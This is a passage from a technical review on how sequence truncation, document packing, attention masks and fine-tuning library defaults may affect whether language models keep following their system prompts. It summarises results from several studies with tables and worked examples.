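These experiments didn't mix whole and truncated sequences, so they don't test whether a marker at the start of a whole sequence would keep a model relying on its opening. A finished assistant's chat template supplies a strong marker by putting a special token in front of the system prompt. Olmo 3's developers kept such tokens out of mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues found that models trained on them at that stage wrote them into their answers, which cut the score on a set of school maths problems from 49.43 to 0. A model built like Olmo 3 first sees the chat markers in fine-tuning, where the system prompt that follows them is nearly always complete. Fine-tuning could therefore teach the model to rely on the opening whenever the marker is present, whatever it learned from truncated web pages, and the bit-process results don't rule this out.

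### What happened when Ding and colleagues reduced truncation

Ding and colleagues tested their idea in 2024 by training pairs of base models, with one model in each pair using concatenate-then-split and the other using best-fit packing. In the two pairs for ordinary text, each model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, with sequences of 2,048 tokens in one pair and 8,192 in the other. In the pair for program code, each model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, with sequences of 2,048 tokens.

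| Test | Concatenated, 2,048 | Packed, 2,048 | Concatenated, 8,192 | Packed, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap (correct) | 35.58% | 41.56% | 37.61% | 40.28% |
| NQ-Swap (correct) | 45.62% | 51.03% | 47.07% | 50.04% |
| Sentences per summary, three requested | 4.89 | 3.13 | 3.72 | 3.23 |
| Reading comprehension (average) | 46.71% | 48.92% | 47.13% | 49.03% |
| Common sense and general knowledge (average) | 64.38% | 64.84% | 63.47% | 64.14% |

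MemoTrap is the closest of these to a test of following instructions. It comes from a contest for tasks that larger models do worse at, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. One item is a request for a quote that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the words "Absence makes the heart grow". The model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder".

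Guessing between two options would score 50%, so all four models did worse than chance. At 2,048 tokens, packing improved the score by six points, but the packed model still preferred the memorised ending in 58% of cases. Packing is unlikely to be the main influence on this test. McKenzie and colleagues found similar declines with size in nearly every family of models they tried, and concluded that the effect doesn't depend much on the corpus or on common variations in pretraining.

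Newer models don't show an equivalent problem with longer reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini mostly kept or improved their accuracy on the contest's tasks as they reasoned for longer.

NQ-Swap tests whether a model answers from a passage rather than from what it memorized in training. It builds on a method from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), which takes a question and a passage that answers it, then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, date, number or place. The model has to give the replacement, even if it memorized the true answer. Packing raised the score by about five points with short sequences and about three with long ones.

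Packing left general knowledge almost unchanged, so the better scores on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap probably don't come from the models remembering less. On TriviaQA, a quiz with no passage to consult, the models trained on 2,048-token sequences scored 57.01% with concatenation and 57.20% with packing. The larger gains came on tasks where the answer depends on the supplied text, as one would expect if packing made the models use their context more.

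In the code experiment, Ding and colleagues checked the generated code with a program that finds names used but never defined. On one set of problems, the share of answers with such an error fell from 5.10% to 2.41%. On another, it fell from 9.52% to 3.97%, a reduction of 58.3%.

### How much of the gain comes from keeping documents whole

The experiment changed two things at once, because the packed models trained with a document mask and the concatenated models trained without one. To separate the two effects, Ding and colleagues trained one more text model at 2,048 tokens, with concatenation and a mask.

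| Training | MemoTrap and NQ-Swap (average) | Reading comprehension (average) | Summaries (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenated, no mask | 40.60% | 46.71% | 12.16 |
| Concatenated, mask | 42.41% | 47.92% | 11.79 |
| Packed, mask | 46.30% | 48.92% | 13.14 |

(ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with one written by a person.)

On MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, the two tests closest to the system prompt question, packing accounts for 3.9 of the 5.7 points gained and the mask for the other 1.8. In reading comprehension, the mask accounts for slightly more than half of the gain. The total gains therefore overstate the effect of truncation. There is no such comparison for the code models or the 8,192-token models, so the mask's share of their gains is unknown.

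The gains from packing on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap were about half as large with sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the difference in summary length fell from 1.76 sentences to 0.49. This fits the truncation explanation, because longer sequences mean fewer cuts for packing to prevent. The concatenated model also did better on all three measures with longer sequences, even though each sequence contained more unrelated text. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the gain from packing was slightly larger with the longer sequences, at 5.1 points compared with 4.5.

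The 8,192-token results are the better guide to recent models, since that length is now common in pretraining and some developers use more. Even for these results, Ding and colleagues report only one model per condition. They used paired significance tests, but without repeated training runs they can't show how much two models would differ if only the random seed changed.

Yin and colleagues later compared the methods while giving small existing models extra pretraining on news, finance and medical text. In the main comparison, best-fit packing improved next-token prediction for all three models in all three subjects. The benefit mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on eight classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. Each model did worse with packing than with concatenation on two to four of the eight tasks, and the average gain was under 0.2 points. Classifying a short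 text hardly tests whether a model uses a document's opening, so this is weak evidence against Ding and colleagues' explanation. But the third premise requires better prediction of whole documents to survive later training, and these results show that it need not.

Developers have not settled on one method since. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes best-fit packing at 8,192 tokens, and *EstLLM* (2026) uses it to adapt models to Estonian, citing Ding and colleagues' results. Mellum2's developers credit packing with reducing errors caused by unrelated documents in the same sequence, but packed sequences still contain unrelated documents, and separating them requires a mask. Beam still uses concatenate-then-split. Its developers say the method's main hazard is packing the pieces of a long document one after another, so they shuffle the pieces. In Olmo 3's long-context stage, Ettinger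 and colleagues found that packing improved scores on synthetic long-text tasks, especially at greater lengths.

*TF3-RO-50M* (2026), from a small Romanian project, describes a model trained on a continuous stream of fables cut every 2,048 tokens, and lists "reducing sensitivity to rigid narrative starts" among the benefits. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but weaker dependence on the opening would be a fault in a model meant to follow a system prompt.

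### From short tests to system prompts

The drop in undefined names is the largest relative effect in the code experiment, but it is weaker evidence about system prompts than it looks. Ding and colleagues describe two errors that truncated code might teach. A model might use a name without defining it, because it has trained on many fragments whose definitions were in another sequence. Or it might overlook a definition that is present and use a different name. Only in the second case does the model fail to use an opening that it can see. Either error can produce an undefined name, so the count doesn't show how often that failure occurred.

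The summary lengths are also ambiguous, for different reasons. Cutting a document separates its ending from its opening, so a model trained on cut documents gets less practice at judging from a text's opening where it should end. That alone could lead to longer summaries. The prompts also contained five worked examples, so a model could copy the right length from them without using the instruction. Finally, we can't tell from the average of 3.13 sentences how many summaries had exactly three.

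These tasks are all short and require a single answer. MemoTrap puts its instruction immediately before the phrase to complete. For summaries, Ding and colleagues took their worked examples from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark that cuts articles to 512 tokens and uses examples of only 50 to 150 tokens. A model that does better on such prompts may use nearby context more, but the prompts don't test whether it would keep following an instruction after thirty replies. In the SEQUOR comparison, even the shortest average conversation length was about 25,000 tokens. A training sequence of 8,192 tokens can't contain text that depends on an opening that far back, whether developers pack or concatenate documents, so keeping short documents whole can't directly teach a model to use an opening at that distance.

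Missing openings also matter less when the rest of the document repeats what they contained. Ding and colleagues show this with their bit process, where a few copies are enough to recover X₀ when p is high. Much ordinary text is similarly repetitive. An article in French is still recognisably French without its first paragraph, and a recipe without its title still mentions flour and an oven. A model can predict most of the remaining text well, so it gets little practice at predicting text when information it needs is missing.

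Some system prompt instructions can also be inferred from recent text. After a few replies in French, a model could continue in French without using the instruction, and the three-bullet format is just as visible in earlier answers. A rule against recommending products above $50 is much harder to infer, because a conversation can go on for many turns without a recommendation. If truncation had taught models to rely on recent text instead of openings, they should stop following rules like this one more often, even when they had followed every rule so far. The low scores for logical rules in StateTrack-Bench fit that prediction, but such rules are also harder to apply than a fixed format, and the benchmark didn't compare models trained on different kinds of sequences.

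## Packing, attention masks and unrelated text that comes first

A training sequence can keep a document whole and still put unrelated text before it. In the toy corpus, best-fit packing put "Snow fell." and "Cats sleep." in one training sequence. Both are complete, but when the model processes "Cats sleep.", its context starts with a sentence about snow, where a system prompt would be. Truncation removes an opening that later text needs, whereas packing without a document mask keeps the opening but puts unrelated text in front of it. A model trained on many such sequences might learn that the start of its context is usually irrelevant.

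### What each mask allows

In the table below, each row is a token in that sequence, and each column is a token it might attend to. Filled circles mark connections that both masks allow, and open circles mark those that the plain causal mask allows but the document mask blocks.

| | Snow | fell | . | (end) | Cats | sleep | . | (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Snow** | ● | | | | | | | |
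| **fell** | ● | ● | | | | | | |
| **.** | ● | ● | ● | | | | | |
| **(end)** | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| **Cats** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | | | |
| **sleep** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | | |
| **.** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | |
| **(end)** | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The plain causal mask allows 36 connections. The document mask removes 16 of them, all running from the second document back to the first.

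In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the probability of a sequence C under a plain causal mask is a product over all its tokens:

P(C) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Under a document mask, it is a product over documents and then over the tokens in each, where d(k, j) is token j of document k:

P(C) = ∏ₖ ∏ⱼ P(d(k, j) | d(k, 1), …, d(k, j−1))

In the example above, "Cats" has nothing before it in its own document, so the model could predict it only from the end token of the document about snow. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) points out that developers must either train the model to guess how an unrelated document begins or leave that prediction out of the loss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes leaving it out and restarting the position count at each document, so that every document begins at the position where a system prompt would begin.

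Longer sequences contain a larger share of unrelated text. If a sequence holds n documents of equal length, only about 1/n of the attention connections stay within a document. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2026) trains on web documents averaging 1,243 tokens. A sequence of 8,192 tokens would hold six or seven documents of that length, and about 85% of the connections would cross a document boundary. At 131,072 tokens, about 99% would. Real documents vary in length, which lowers these shares because more of the connections fall within the long documents.

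### Four ways to fill a sequence

According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on packed documents with a plain causal mask, without a document mask, to save computing time, and the common open-source training frameworks followed. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) proposed a document mask for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, but the plain mask remained standard for models that generate text.

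In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested what this saving cost. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers, using sequences of either 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. They built the sequences in four ways:

- They packed random documents together, with a plain causal mask.
- They packed random documents from one source together, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, with a plain causal mask.
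- They packed similar documents together, with a plain causal mask. Starting from a random document, they repeatedly added the one most similar to the last, according to BM25, a search-engine score that rewards shared words.
- They used a document mask.

All four methods cut a document where the sequence ran out of space, so they should truncate about the same amount. This comparison therefore tests the effect of unrelated text better than the main comparison by Ding and colleagues, which changed packing and masking together.

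Perplexity, the measure in the table's middle columns, is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 9 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The last two columns average six tests in which the model answers questions about passages in the prompt.

| Sequences | Perplexity, 2,048 | Perplexity, 8,192 | Passage questions, 2,048 | Passage questions, 8,192 |
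|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 9.172 | 9.065 | 30.3% | 29.6% |
| One source | 8.831 | 8.851 | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Similar documents | 8.550 | 8.289 | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| Document mask | 8.410 | 8.079 | 32.5% | 33.2% |

(For similar documents at 8,192 tokens, the paper prints an average of 34.54% on passage questions, but its six individual scores average 32.7%.)

The mask lowered perplexity by 8% with short sequences and 11% with long ones, compared with random packing. The effect was largest for code, where perplexity with long sequences fell by a third, from 7.496 to 5.010. Packing similar documents together achieved most of this gain without a mask, so the main problem with random packing seems to be that the earlier text is irrelevant.

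Not all of the gain came from better use of context. The masked models also did better on general knowledge questions with no passage to consult, scoring 11.0% against 8.0% with long sequences. Those prompts contained 48 worked examples, so distraction could still have contributed to the difference, but the masked models may also have been better overall. A better model would score higher on passage questions even if it gave early text no more weight.

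The mask made much less difference in a larger model. In Ding and colleagues' 2024 experiments, adding a mask to concatenate-then-split lowered perplexity from 9.64 to 9.53, or about 1%. Their model had ten times as many parameters as Zhao and colleagues' model and trained on more than three times as many tokens. It may have learned to ignore unrelated documents without a mask, though the two projects also used different data. Zhao and colleagues warn that larger models might give different results.

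### Attention to the wrong document

To test whether models can ignore an unrelated document, Zhao and colleagues joined two random documents with an end token, making the first 256 tokens long. They measured how much of the attention from each token in the second document went to the first, averaged over all layers. In the models trained without a mask, this share fell as the second document went on, but it was still 45% to 52% up to the 256th token.

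Attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens would also give the first document 50% at that point, so the models were by then avoiding distraction little better than an even spread would. They did much better near the start of the second document, where an even spread would give the first document nearly all the attention.

The figure probably also overstates how much the models used the unrelated text. The first token of the input came from the unrelated document, and first tokens often act as attention sinks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that even an ordinary first token acts as a sink in models trained on packed text without a document mask. The test counts attention to the sink as distraction, although that attention may carry almost no information about the document.

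In a test more relevant to system prompts, Zhao and colleagues gave the models 30 documents and a question that only one of the documents answered, and moved that document to different places in the prompt. Among the models trained on 8,192-token sequences, the one trained with a mask and the one trained on similar documents tended to answer more accurately than the other two when the answer was at the beginning or in the middle.

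This is the best evidence here that unrelated text in pretraining weakens a model's use of early text. But the advantage in the middle suggests that models generally have trouble finding information among distractions, in addition to any special neglect of openings. The test also asks for a fact, so it is closer to testing recall than to testing whether a model keeps following an instruction.

### Discounting openings or discounting other documents

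Unrelated text could do lasting harm by teaching the model to give less weight to distant text in general, including its system prompt. In an unmasked sequence of 8,192 tokens, the first few hundred usually belong to a document that ended much earlier. They rarely help with a prediction near the end and can make it worse, so training reduces their influence.

But the model could learn a narrower rule, which is to disregard whatever comes before an end-of-document token. If A and B are two documents chosen independently, then A says nothing about how B will continue:

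P(next token | A, (end), B) = P(next token | B)

When document A is packed before an unrelated document B, an ideal predictor would ignore A once it had seen the end-of-document token between them. It would still use all of B, including its opening. A system prompt is like the opening of B, because normally no end-of-document token separates it from the text that follows. A model that learned to ignore only the text before such a token would therefore still be influenced by its system prompt.

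The objection is reasonable because models do use the end token. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the end token between two documents with a line break, perplexity rose by 13.5% to 15.3% for the three models trained without a mask. It fell by 0.7% for the masked model, which had never trained on text after another document's end token. The unmasked models had evidently learned to predict differently after the end token. Their attention to the unrelated document rose by only 3.4% to 4.6% when the token was missing, another sign that the amount of attention is a poor measure of influence.

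*First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026) shows the narrow rule operating in a small model with 110 million parameters. Liu changed the attention mechanism so that a later token can permanently lower the weight of earlier ones, which makes it possible to see when each token loses its influence. The model trained on packed sequences of 2,048 tokens and could attend across document boundaries.

By the end of training, nine of the model's 144 attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) had specialised in document boundaries. Each kept at least 80% of the tokens within a document and at most 5% of those from earlier documents. In one stretch of text, a head dropped 36 of 39 earlier tokens at the end-of-document token and the other three at the start token that followed. In every layer, earlier documents received between 0.2% and 10% of the attention on average, compared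 with the 42% they would have received if attention had been spread evenly.

So a model can learn to forget earlier documents while still remembering text within the current one, even without a mask. But Liu's mechanism makes this unusually easy, and the evidence comes from exploratory checks on 12 stretches of text in one training run. Most of the forgetting was also unrelated to document boundaries, since in 90 of the 144 heads, tokens typically lost their influence within 64 positions whether or not a document had ended.

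The 30-document test is evidence that the narrow rule is not a complete explanation. The documents in such a prompt presumably have no end-of-document tokens between them, so if models had learned only to disregard text before that token, random packing should not have hurt their use of the early documents. It did, which suggests that models also discount earlier text to some extent when no end-of-document token follows it. However, the experiment does not rule out that the unmasked models used the early documents less well because they were weaker overall.

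Models may also treat more than one kind of token as a boundary. Freeburg tested five base models on prose with chapter titles and similar headings. Removing a heading made the following text harder to predict, but changing its notation made no measurable difference. If models recognise the ends of documents this flexibly, a turn marker or a sudden change of subject might lead them to discount earlier parts of a conversation somewhat. This is speculative, because a new chapter does not make the previous one irrelevant, and Freeburg did not measure how much weight the models gave to earlier text.

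Chat templates also affect the risk. In the Apertus conversation described earlier, a dedicated marker closes the system block. If a template instead closed every reply with the end-of-document token from pretraining, that token would separate the system prompt from all later turns. Fine-tuning would have to teach the model that the token no longer means what it did in pretraining. A direct test would insert the token after an instruction in otherwise identical prompts and compare models trained with and without a mask. If the narrow rule is right, the model trained without a mask would follow the instruction less often only when the token is present.

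### What developers do now

Meta used a document mask throughout the training of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the mask had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but was important in continued pretraining on very long sequences. That fits the arithmetic above, since almost all the text in a long sequence of short documents is unrelated to any one of them.

By contrast, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes packing without a document mask for a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using a mask in pretraining and notes the difference from V3. The two V4 models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, with sequences that grew from 4,000 tokens to a million. DeepSeek also changed the attention mechanism and the optimiser, so we could learn little about the mask's effect by comparing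 V3 with V4.

Olmo 3's developers use a mask only in the long-context stage. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) supports masking at that stage. When Llama 3 8B was trained further on sequences of 64,000 tokens, the mask improved results on both long and short inputs. However, Llama 3 8B had already been trained with a mask, which may have put the unmasked version at a disadvantage.

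Smaller projects have found modest gains from document masks in ordinary pretraining. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean and English model, compared four masks on a small trial model. The average score was 44.48% with a document mask and 43.38% with a plain causal mask, and the final model used the document mask. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports a consistent advantage from the document mask in adapting a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. Its developers considered the mask more fundamental than the other techniques they tried.

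Attention masks no longer slow training much. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that a mask slowed training by 4% with efficient software, and by 32% or 52% with two simpler methods. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil model built on a $5,000 budget, reports a slowdown of about 2% on a single processor. The software splits each sequence at its end-of-text tokens and passes the pieces to the attention code separately.

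With long sequences, a mask can even save time, because the software can skip the blocked connections. Xu and colleagues used one to extend the context window of Apertus 1.5. Training at 131,072 tokens took about as much compute as training the previous version at 65,536.

The growing use of document masks limits how much unrelated text can explain. A model trained with a document mask from the start could never attend to earlier, unrelated documents, so it cannot have learned from them to discount the start of its context. Llama 3.1 8B comes from a family trained with such a mask, yet in the *IHDec* tests it usually broke its system prompt when the user contradicted it. Differences in fine-tuning could explain why it put the user first, but the result still shows that masking alone does not make a model prioritize its system prompt.

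### When the earlier text is related

A mask also blocks useful connections between documents. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, Zhao and colleagues got better results from packing similar documents together than from masking. With long sequences, packing similar documents scored 14.5%, masking 12.6% and random packing 10.5%. Training on similar neighbours gives a model practice at using one text to predict another, which a document mask prevents.

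*Structured Packing in LLM Training Improves Long Context Utilization* (2023) had already found a similar benefit. In one set of experiments, the researchers briefly trained models with 270 million parameters on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Packing related documents together improved the models' predictions on long texts more than packing random ones did. The gain shrank as the researchers made the search for related documents less accurate, which suggests that it came from the documents being related.

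Kim and colleagues have the clearest evidence that the value of a mask depends on what it hides. They trained models with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, usually going through the data several times. To get more from this text, they had Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly rewrite each document in the style of a Wikipedia article.

When models trained only on the original documents, a mask lowered the loss on new web text. When the rewritten versions were shuffled among the originals, the mask made no difference beyond random variation. The researchers then joined all the versions of each document end to end into what they call a megadoc, and removed the mask so that the model could connect them. This worked better than shuffling the versions, whether or not the shuffled data was masked.

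With 32 versions of each document, shuffled training performed as well as training without rewrites on 1.48 times as much real data. Megadocs raised this to 1.64 times. In a smaller comparison with eight versions, putting the original last worked slightly better than putting it first. Kim and colleagues suggest that learning to predict a detailed original from its simpler rewrites is more useful than the reverse. Predicting the original this way also requires the model to use text from before an end token.

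In earlier experiments, Kim and colleagues also saw a large gain from removing the mask when they used related news articles or web pages sorted by time of collection instead of artificial text. The gain appeared only when the model went through the data more than once, which large developers may do less often than researchers with 200 million tokens. The models were also too small to follow instructions reliably, so the experiments measured prediction and could not show whether megadocs would strengthen a system prompt.

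At least one developer has deliberately left out the mask. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes sequences that combine documents in different languages, such as English and Korean, and let attention pass between them, and it argues that a mask would hide useful correspondences between the languages. The equivalent for instructions would be a sequence whose earlier text regularly determines what a good continuation looks like, as a system prompt does for the conversation after it.

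## Conversations and agent records separated from their instructions

Conversations and agent records depend on their openings more than most training text does. An agent record lists the steps an AI system took on a task, including its calls to outside tools such as a search engine, and usually starts with the instructions and tool definitions that apply to the rest. A cut that removes this opening but keeps the replies matches the hypothesis more closely than any truncated web page does, because the model trains on an assistant's answers without the system prompt that guided them.

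### One record, cut at the head and at the tail

Suppose an agent record has 1,200 tokens and a training sequence holds 1,000. The system prompt takes up the first 200 tokens. It defines a weather tool, requires every call to use Fahrenheit, and tells the assistant to ask for confirmation before deleting an alert. Five exchanges of 200 tokens each follow. In each of the first four, a user in Bern asks about the weather and the assistant calls the tool in Fahrenheit. In the fifth, the user asks the assistant to delete an alert, and the assistant asks whether the user is sure.

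A head cut keeps the last 1,000 tokens and removes exactly the system prompt, while a tail cut keeps the first 1,000 and removes the fifth exchange. The table lists what the model could use to predict each part.

| Training text | First call in Fahrenheit | Next three calls | Request for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | System prompt | System prompt or earlier calls | System prompt |
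| Head cut | Nothing | Earlier calls | Nothing |
| Tail cut | System prompt | System prompt or earlier calls | (not in the sequence) |

After the start of the record is cut off, the model has to predict a call to a tool that its context doesn't mention, using a unit that a user in Bern would probably not expect. Training still makes that call more likely, so the model may learn to call tools that nobody has defined. It can predict each of the next three calls by copying the previous one, which gives it practice at continuing its own recent behaviour without instructions.

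The tail cut leaves the system prompt in context for every remaining reply, so it does not teach the model to reply without its instructions. But it removes the reply furthest from the system prompt, the only late reply that depends on it. A model trained mostly on records like this would get little practice at following an instruction late in a conversation.

Even in the whole record, only two of the five replies require the system prompt. The number of training conversations that keep their system prompts therefore overstates how much practice a model gets at using them.

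Concatenate-then-split can produce both kinds of fragment from one record. If the record starts at the beginning of a sequence, that sequence contains the system prompt and the first four exchanges, and the next starts with the fifth exchange and no system prompt.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next's packing study

In an appendix to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (March 2026), the Qwen Team argue that concatenate-then-split is especially harmful for agent records. These records typically define their tools, and the format for calling them, only at the beginning. The team say random cuts therefore prevent models from learning to follow the format. In a pilot study, they compared four ways of filling sequences before choosing a method for mid-training.

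Two of the four are concatenate-then-split and best-fit packing. The other two are simple changes to concatenation. Restart-last-document starts each new sequence with the full document that the previous sequence cut off. Pad-last-document does the same and also replaces the cut-off fragment with padding, which has no effect on training. The table shows all four applied to documents A, B and C, which have five, six and three tokens, with sequences of eight tokens.

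| Method | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Sequence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenate-then-split | A (whole), B (1–3) | B (4–6), C (whole) | |
| Restart-last-document | A (whole), B (1–3) | B (whole), C (1–2) | C (whole) |
| Pad-last-document | A (whole), padding | B (whole), padding | C (whole) |
| Best-fit packing | B (whole), padding | A (whole), C (whole) | |

Only concatenate-then-split produces a fragment that lacks its document's opening (tokens 4 to 6 of B). Restarting documents prevents such fragments, but the model trains twice on the openings of B and C. In a real corpus, most of this extra training is on the beginnings of long documents, because long documents are cut more often. For an agent record, the model gets more practice at predicting the tool definitions and perhaps the first few calls, but little more practice at following the definitions later in the record.

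For documents too long for one sequence, the team compared cutting them into chunks ("split"), letting the chunks overlap ("slide") and discarding them ("drop").

They then asked the trained models to write patches, or sets of edits, to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The models worked from a location they had predicted, from the correct snippet of code, or from the whole file. The results below are averages over these three settings. Patch similarity measures how close the model's patch is to the correct one.

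| Method | Documents cut | Patch similarity | Empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenate-then-split | 30.2% | 16.68% | 38.94% |
| Restart-last-document | 17.8% | 17.24% | 35.84% |
| Pad-last-document | 0% | 16.86% | 34.44% |
| Best-fit packing | 0% | 17.82% | 36.26% |
| Best-fit packing, split | 0% | 20.17% | 25.01% |
| Best-fit packing, slide | 0% | 20.15% | 25.14% |
| Best-fit packing, drop | 0% | 20.84% | 24.34% |

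These figures do not test the argument about tools. The team chose an evaluation without agent interaction to save effort, so the models never had to follow a tool format defined earlier in their context. Some patches might have been empty because a model failed to write its edit in the required format, but the team do not report the causes.

Restart-last-document is the best comparison for head truncation because it removes every head cut and leaves the tail cuts. It raised patch similarity by 0.6 points and reduced empty patches by 3.1 points, or about 15 patches out of the roughly 500 bugs per setting that the percentages imply. When the models had the correct snippet, restarting documents was slightly worse than plain concatenation on both measures. The team reports no error bars or repeated runs, and differences this small could be due to chance.

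The results are less regular than their conclusion that eliminating cuts "steadily improves performance". Pad-last-document cut no documents and needed 22% more training tokens to make up for the padding, yet its patches were less similar to the correct ones than restart-last-document's. Best-fit packing on its own left more patches empty than either of these methods.

The largest improvement came from adding the rule for splitting very long documents to best-fit packing, which reduced empty patches from 36% to 25%. The appendix does not describe what plain best-fit packing did with these documents, so it is unclear why splitting helped. Splitting also creates chunks without openings, which the reported 0% evidently does not count. Its results were still within 0.7 points of those from dropping long documents on both measures. If training on text without its opening did serious damage, dropping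 long documents should have helped more, although dropping them also loses whatever the model could have learned from them. The team chose splitting for the main training run.

In the same report, the team also trained models on records from several agent frameworks, which are programs that supply a model with its tools and instructions. Training on records from one framework carried over poorly to others. The models may have memorised tool formats, since a model that reads the format from the start of its context should adapt to a new framework fairly well. But the frameworks also differ in the tools they offer and in how they organise the work, and either difference could explain the poor transfer.

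### How fine-tuning libraries cut conversations

Models see most of their example conversations during supervised fine-tuning, and the common software for it rarely separates replies from their system prompts by default. TRL, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, limits each conversation to 1,024 tokens unless the developer changes the setting. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation states that the library keeps the start of a longer conversation, and that the next major version will remove the option to keep the end instead. With the default limit, the weather record would keep its system prompt and lose its last 176 tokens, which are most of the exchange about deleting an alert.

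In *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, TRL maintainer albertvillanova (2026) proposed always keeping the start of sequences that are too long when training on pairs of better and worse answers. Another maintainer then checked several other libraries and found that they rarely keep the end by default. Torchtune offers that as an option, LLaMA-Factory mostly preserves the beginning, and Axolotl drops pairs that are too long. OpenRLHF replaces the last remaining token with an end-of-sequence token, which could teach a model to stop in the middle of an answer.

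The ms-swift library, from the Chinese model-sharing platform ModelScope, deletes long conversations by default. According to its *Command Line Parameters*, developers can instead truncate them from the left, which would normally remove the system prompt first. They can also split long examples into several pieces, but only in pretraining.

Documentation from Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, describes the clearest route to a head cut. Its software shortens the prompt or the user's messages before it shortens the responses, and developers can set it to keep the end of the prompt. If the system prompt comes at the start, this setting removes the instructions and keeps the replies.

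Deleting overlong conversations avoids training the model on misleading examples, but it removes the conversations with the longest gap between an instruction and a reply. This loss can be small. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a fine-tuning limit of 16,384 tokens excluded fewer than 1% of conversations. Late turns may also add less than expected. In *TurnWise* (2026), models fine-tuned on added conversations cut after two user turns scored 20.7 on one multi-turn test, the same as models whose added conversations were cut after eight.

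Cutting off the end of a training example can do more damage when the opening is very long. In *From Language to Action in Arabic*, Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model to call tools in response to Arabic requests. When each example included all the tool definitions, the text often exceeded 4,900 tokens, but the limit was 2,048. The software cut the examples off before the assistant's call, so the model trained on the tool definitions but not on the calls that used them. The researchers then reduced each example to five tools, normally the correct one and four chosen at random. This brought the median prompt down to about 793 tokens, and every example fitted within the limit.

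This mistake is the reverse of the one in the hypothesis, since it kept the instructions and removed the behaviour. The resulting model could still fail in the same way, by not following the tool definitions at the start of its context. A developer who saw only the finished model could not tell which kind of cut caused the failure.

### Several system prompts in one sequence

Fine-tuning software often packs several conversations into one sequence, as pretraining software does with documents. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes packing all the fine-tuning examples for an NVIDIA model into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, with the available tools listed in the system prompt. A sequence of that length could hold hundreds of short conversations, some with contradictory instructions.

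If attention could cross from one conversation to another, the model would have to learn to disregard the system prompt at the start of the sequence in every conversation after the first, because it would apply only to that one. This would teach the model to ignore early instructions more directly than an unrelated web page would, because the text to ignore would be a system prompt. The model could instead learn the narrower rule of following only the most recent system prompt, which would do no harm in a normal conversation.

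Current software can prevent the problem. When ms-swift joins the conversations in a batch, it stops the model from attending to one conversation while processing another. TRL's default packing uses a similar method, though Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* warns that examples may contaminate one another without suitable attention software.

By default, TRL uses best-fit packing and discards whatever exceeds the length limit. Developers can instead have it split long conversations, which leaves the later pieces without a system prompt, or use concatenate-then-split, which may also mix unrelated examples. The documentation says concatenate-then-split hurts performance and cites the Qwen Team's report. The evidence for that warning is therefore a pilot study of code patches, although the guide is about fine-tuning on conversations.

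### Keeping the system prompt visible but out of the loss

Even when a conversation is whole, the loss usually covers only the assistant's tokens. Developers exclude the rest with a loss mask, which, unlike a document mask, hides nothing from the model and only determines which tokens it learns to predict. If mₜ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for all others, the loss is:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

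A loss mask over the system prompt doesn't prevent a model from learning to follow it. The prompt's tokens have mₜ = 0, so failing to predict them adds nothing to the loss, but they are still among the earlier tokens x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ that the model uses to predict each reply. If attending to the word "Fahrenheit" in the system prompt makes the correct tool call more likely, training strengthens that attention.

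Most tokens in a conversation may not count towards the loss. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the Indian company Gnani.AI estimates that about 15 billion of the 80.5 billion token positions (19%) in its fine-tuning run did. The 80.5 billion figure includes some padding.

Libraries differ in which tokens they include in the training loss by default. When fine-tuning, ms-swift includes all the assistant's replies and excludes the system prompt, user messages and tool output. TRL includes every token of a conversation unless the developer turns on a setting that limits the loss to assistant messages. A model trained with TRL's default also learns to predict system prompts, but its replies depend on them in the same way.

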